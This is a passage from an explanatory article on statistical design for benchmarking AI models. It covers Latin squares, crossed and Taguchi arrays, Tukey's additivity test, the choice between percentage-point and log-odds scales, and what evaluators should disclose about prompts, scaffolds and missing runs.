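The remaining risk is that a model interacts with two or more nuisance factors at once. Suppose model C loses 16 points whenever prompt 3 appears in language 1, whatever the scaffold. Its true average loss is 1 point, and the crossed plan estimates this correctly because it includes each pair of prompt and language once. But the square assigns only one scaffold to that pair, so C appears to lose 4 points with that scaffold and nothing with the others. The average gap is wrong only if a model interacts with all three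 nuisance factors together, as when a fault affects one model under one specific combination of prompt, language and scaffold.

Spreading the same number of answers over more runs also narrows the confidence interval. With 8,000 answers in total, the 16-run array has 500 questions per run and 3 residual degrees of freedom, and the half-width of its 95 percent interval for a gap is about 2.3 times the noise of a 500-question run. The 64-run crossed plan has only 125 questions per run, but its 18 degrees of freedom help reduce the half-width to 1.5 times that noise. The full factorial, with about 31 questions per run, reduces it to 1.4 times. So if questions are plentiful and runs add no overhead beyond their answers, there is little reason to stop at 64 runs. The crossed plan makes most sense for agent benchmarks, which have few tasks to divide among runs.

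A tester limited to 16 runs can still cross models with test conditions. The tester randomly combines the prompts, languages and scaffolds into four conditions, using each level once, and runs all four models under each condition. Interactions among the nuisance factors then cancel when models are compared, which they don't in the 16-run array, and the residual has 9 degrees of freedom instead of 3. But prompts, languages and scaffolds change together, so the tester can't tell which of them suits which model. The array is better for a tester who also wants to rank the prompts.

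The right error term depends on whether the nuisance factors are fixed or random. The tester can use the residual if they are fixed, but if they are random, the three model-by-nuisance interactions also contribute to the error. *Teaching Design of Experiments using Hasse diagrams* (2019) notes that when the treatments interact with both rows and columns, there is no exact F-test for the treatments because no single mean square can serve as the denominator. The tester then needs an approximate test or a mixed model.

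### Taguchi's crossed arrays

Taguchi's followers use the same layout in industry. They divide the factors into *control factors*, which the engineer sets in the finished product, and *noise factors*, which nobody can control once a customer has the product. The engineer lists combinations of control factors in an *inner array* and combinations of noise factors in an *outer array*, then tests every row of one with every row of the other.

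*Use of indicator functions to enumerate cross-array designs without direct product structure* (Aoki and Noro, 2022) describes a common case that combines eight runs of six control factors with four runs of three noise factors, all with two levels. The resulting 32 runs are enough to estimate all nine main effects and all 18 interactions between a control factor and a noise factor. Aoki and Noro looked for a smaller design with 24 runs and found some with good balance. But no 24-run design can estimate all those effects, because there are 28 unknowns including the overall mean.

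In a model comparison, the inner array is the list of four models and the outer array is the 16 conditions. A developer could add other choices to the inner array, such as reasoning effort.

Engineers want to measure these interactions because they can exploit them. *Targeted Variance Reduction* (2024) describes them as fundamental to *robust parameter design*, which looks for control settings that make a product less sensitive to noise. A buyer who can't control how users word their requests might likewise accept a model with a slightly lower average score if its scores vary less between prompts.

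### Repeats and a partner square

Testing additivity requires runs that share factor levels. If effects are additive, then apart from noise, model A's score on prompt 1 plus model B's score on prompt 2 equals A's score on prompt 2 plus B's score on prompt 1. *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test* (2026) shows that a *Latin hypercube*, a plan in which no two runs share a value of any factor, contains no such relations and so can't test additivity. Sixteen runs on an 8 by 2 grid contain seven. A tester who draws a new prompt and a new language for every run can't test additivity either, for the same reason.

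Even with shared levels, a large residual could be noise or interaction. Repeating some runs separates the two. In the crossed plan, the tester might repeat four of the 16 conditions with all four models, for 16 extra runs. Once any shift common to the four models is removed, the repeats give 4 × 3 = 12 degrees of freedom for noise. A residual mean square more than about 2.6 times the noise mean square is significant at the 5 percent level. The test is not sensitive, and would miss the remaining interactions about two times in three if they had the same variance as the noise.

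The repeats have to redraw whatever differs between conditions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the intergovernmental International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends several trials per item to measure sampling variation. Repeating trials on the same items is enough if every condition uses those items. If each condition has its own batch of items, repeated trials on those batches understate the noise, and ordinary differences between batches will look like interactions.

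For a single Latin square, a second square makes a good check. In the earlier example where prompts and languages interacted, the square with rows ABC, BCA and CAB showed no gap between models A and C, although C's true lead was 8 points. Its orthogonal partner has rows ABC, CAB and BCA, and the same interaction gives these scores:

| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A: 69 | B: 64 | C: 59 |
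| Prompt 2 | C: 79 | A: 62 | B: 69 |
| Prompt 3 | B: 77 | C: 84 | A: 67 |

Model A now averages 66 and C averages 74, a gap of 8. Without noise, additive effects would give the same gap in both squares, so the tester knows something is wrong. The two gaps alone don't show which square to believe, and their average, 4, is also wrong.

A better approach is to compare models that ran under the same condition. With prompt 2 in language 2, C scored 70 in the first square and A scored 62 in the partner. With prompt 3 in language 2, A scored 76 and C scored 84. Both comparisons give C's true lead of 8 points, because the prompt-by-language interaction affects both models equally. But they leave out prompt 1, where the two squares repeat the same three runs. If C's lead were 2, 8 and 14 points on the three prompts, these comparisons would average 11 points instead of 8. Another 12 runs would complete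 the full factorial and remove that problem.

The two squares can also give the same wrong result. Suppose effects are additive, except that every model scores 9 points higher than expected on prompt 1 in language 1. Both squares test model A on that combination, so both raise A's mean by 3 points and show C leading by 5. Relabelling the models at random before the second square makes this less likely.

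### Tukey's test

The statistician John Tukey published a test in 1949 that needs no repeats. It applies to a table with one score per cell, such as models by prompts, and looks for one particular pattern: an interaction proportional to the product of the row effect and the column effect. The sum of squares for this pattern is

$$\frac{\left[\sum_{i,j} y_{ij}\,(\bar{y}_{i\cdot}-\bar{y})(\bar{y}_{\cdot j}-\bar{y})\right]^2}{\sum_i(\bar{y}_{i\cdot}-\bar{y})^2\;\sum_j(\bar{y}_{\cdot j}-\bar{y})^2},$$

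where $\bar{y}_{i\cdot}$ is the mean of row $i$, $\bar{y}_{\cdot j}$ the mean of column $j$ and $\bar{y}$ the overall mean. It uses one degree of freedom. The tester compares it with the mean square of whatever interaction is left, which has $(a-1)(b-1)-1$ degrees of freedom for $a$ rows and $b$ columns, or 8 in a 4 by 4 table.

Suppose model A scores 64, 66 and 68 on three prompts, B scores 64, 70 and 76, and C scores 64, 74 and 84. The gaps between models are wider on prompts that are easier overall. The formula gives 64, which is the entire interaction sum of squares.

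Now suppose A scores 58, 66 and 74, B scores 68, 70 and 72, and C scores 66, 74 and 82. The row and column means are the same as before. B leads A by 10 points on prompt 1 and trails by 2 on prompt 3, but the formula gives zero. B's mean equals the overall mean, so B's scores contribute nothing, and the contributions of A and C cancel.

Šimeček and Šimečková (2012), in *Modification of Tukey's Additivity Test*, found the same weakness in simulated tables with 10 rows and 10 or 50 columns. Tukey's test was good at detecting interactions that were products of the main effects, but it missed interactions that followed a different pattern across the columns, even when they were large and the table had 50 columns. Tests for any dominant pattern in the residuals did much better on these interactions. Šimeček and Šimečková also modified Tukey's test by re-estimating the row and column effects together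 with the interaction. The modified test had nearly as much power as the original against product interactions and much more against others. It gives slightly too many false positives in small tables, so they recommend finding the threshold by permutation or simulation when there are fewer than 20 rows or columns, as in most comparisons of AI models.

Tukey extended his test for non-additivity to Latin squares in a 1955 paper listed by Sabbaghi and Rubin. In a 3 by 3 square, the test leaves only one degree of freedom for error, so it is unlikely to detect an effect unless the effect is very large.

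### Interactions that come from the scale

Measuring scores in percentage points may create the kind of interaction that Tukey's test detects. Suppose two models answer 90 and 95 percent of questions correctly in one language, and 55 and 72 percent in a harder one. The *log-odds* of a proportion $p$ are $\log[p/(1-p)]$, using natural logarithms.

| | Easier language | Harder language | Loss in log-odds |
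|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% (2.20) | 55% (0.20) | 2.00 |
| Model B | 95% (2.94) | 72% (0.94) | 2.00 |
| Gap in percentage points | 5 | 17 | |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.75 | 0.75 | |

The gap more than triples in percentage points but stays the same in log-odds. Measuring in percentage points can also make nuisance factors interact, which can bias a small balanced plan. Suppose two identical models score 95 percent with an easy prompt in an easy language, and a hard prompt and a hard language each lower the log-odds by 2. Either alone lowers the score to 72 percent, and both lower it to 26 percent. A 2 by 2 Latin square might run one model under the easiest and hardest conditions, for an average of 60 percent, and the other under the two mixed conditions, for an average of 72 percent. The models then appear 12 points apart, even though both average 0.94 in log-odds.

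Log-odds are therefore the better scale for an additive equation when items are marked right or wrong and some scores are near 0 or 100 percent, or when conditions differ widely in difficulty. The tester should fit the equation to individual answers or counts, because a run with every answer correct has infinite log-odds. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematics questions across languages, fitted an equation this way to 69,000 groups of 20 questions. It also published the constants for converting its predictors back to their original units.

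Some interactions remain when results are measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* used 6,255 runs to test, in log-odds, whether scaffolds affect some models differently from others. Adding the interaction improved the fit far more than chance would (chi-squared = 83, 8 degrees of freedom), so the interaction was not just a result of measuring in percentage points. The fitting procedure did not fully converge with the interaction included, so the estimate of the interaction's size is less reliable than the evidence that it exists.

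A transformation can also create interactions. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, points out that if effects are additive on one scale, any non-linear change of scale produces an interaction that a large enough study will detect. Trying several scales and reporting only the tidiest result would be a mistake.

The answer may still have to be in percentage points. A company with 1,000 requests in each language would get 50 more correct answers from model B in the easier language and 170 more in the harder one, a difference that does not show in log-odds, where the gap is 0.75 in both. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) fitted its equation directly to right and wrong answers for a similar reason, so its main coefficient is the average difference in accuracy between a model's programming interface and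 its chatbot.

A tester can also fit the equation in log-odds and report percentage points, as long as they convert each prediction to a percentage before averaging. Model A's predicted scores of 90 and 55 percent in the two languages average 72.5 percent. Averaging the log-odds before converting gives 77 percent, which is not the model's average accuracy.

### What to disclose

Readers could not carry out any of these checks on most published scores. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose scores for the same model on the same benchmark differed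 by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading it was still unclear which score to cite. They then audited eight agent benchmark papers and the papers for four older benchmarks that don't involve agents. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, the agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. A single auditor did the scoring, so another might have given somewhat different marks.

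A report on a balanced comparison should first give the levels: the full text of each prompt in each language, the source of each translation, and the exact version of each scaffold. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that a developer can attach an existing version label to new software, so they recommend a digest, a code computed from the software's contents. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, advises evaluators to describe how they built and checked test questions, rather than publish them, if publication would help people misuse a model or let developers train on the questions.

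The report should also explain how the tester chose the levels. If someone tried ten prompts and kept the four that suited one model, balancing those four does not make the comparison fair. The International Network's guidance recommends that evaluators record the settings they tried and discarded.

The write-up then gives the square or array, the score of every run and the method of randomisation. If prompt 3 turns out to have been badly translated into language 1, readers can see which model ran on that combination. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recommends publishing the origin of each cell's result and dating the leaderboard. Dates matter because a rerun may soon be impossible. By August 2026, ten of the 15 models named in the paper were no longer available.

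Missing runs need particular care in a small plan. In the first example of a Latin square, C scored 63, 74 and 85. If the run that scored 85 had timed out, C's average would have fallen from 74 to 68.5, below B's 70, only because C had no score on the easiest prompt and language. Least squares can recover the missing 85 exactly from the other eight scores, but this assumes additive effects and leaves one degree of freedom for error. If a run timed out because the model struggled, rather than because of a network fault, counting it as a failure may be more accurate than estimating its score. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) lists missing and deliberately excluded records separately for each configuration.
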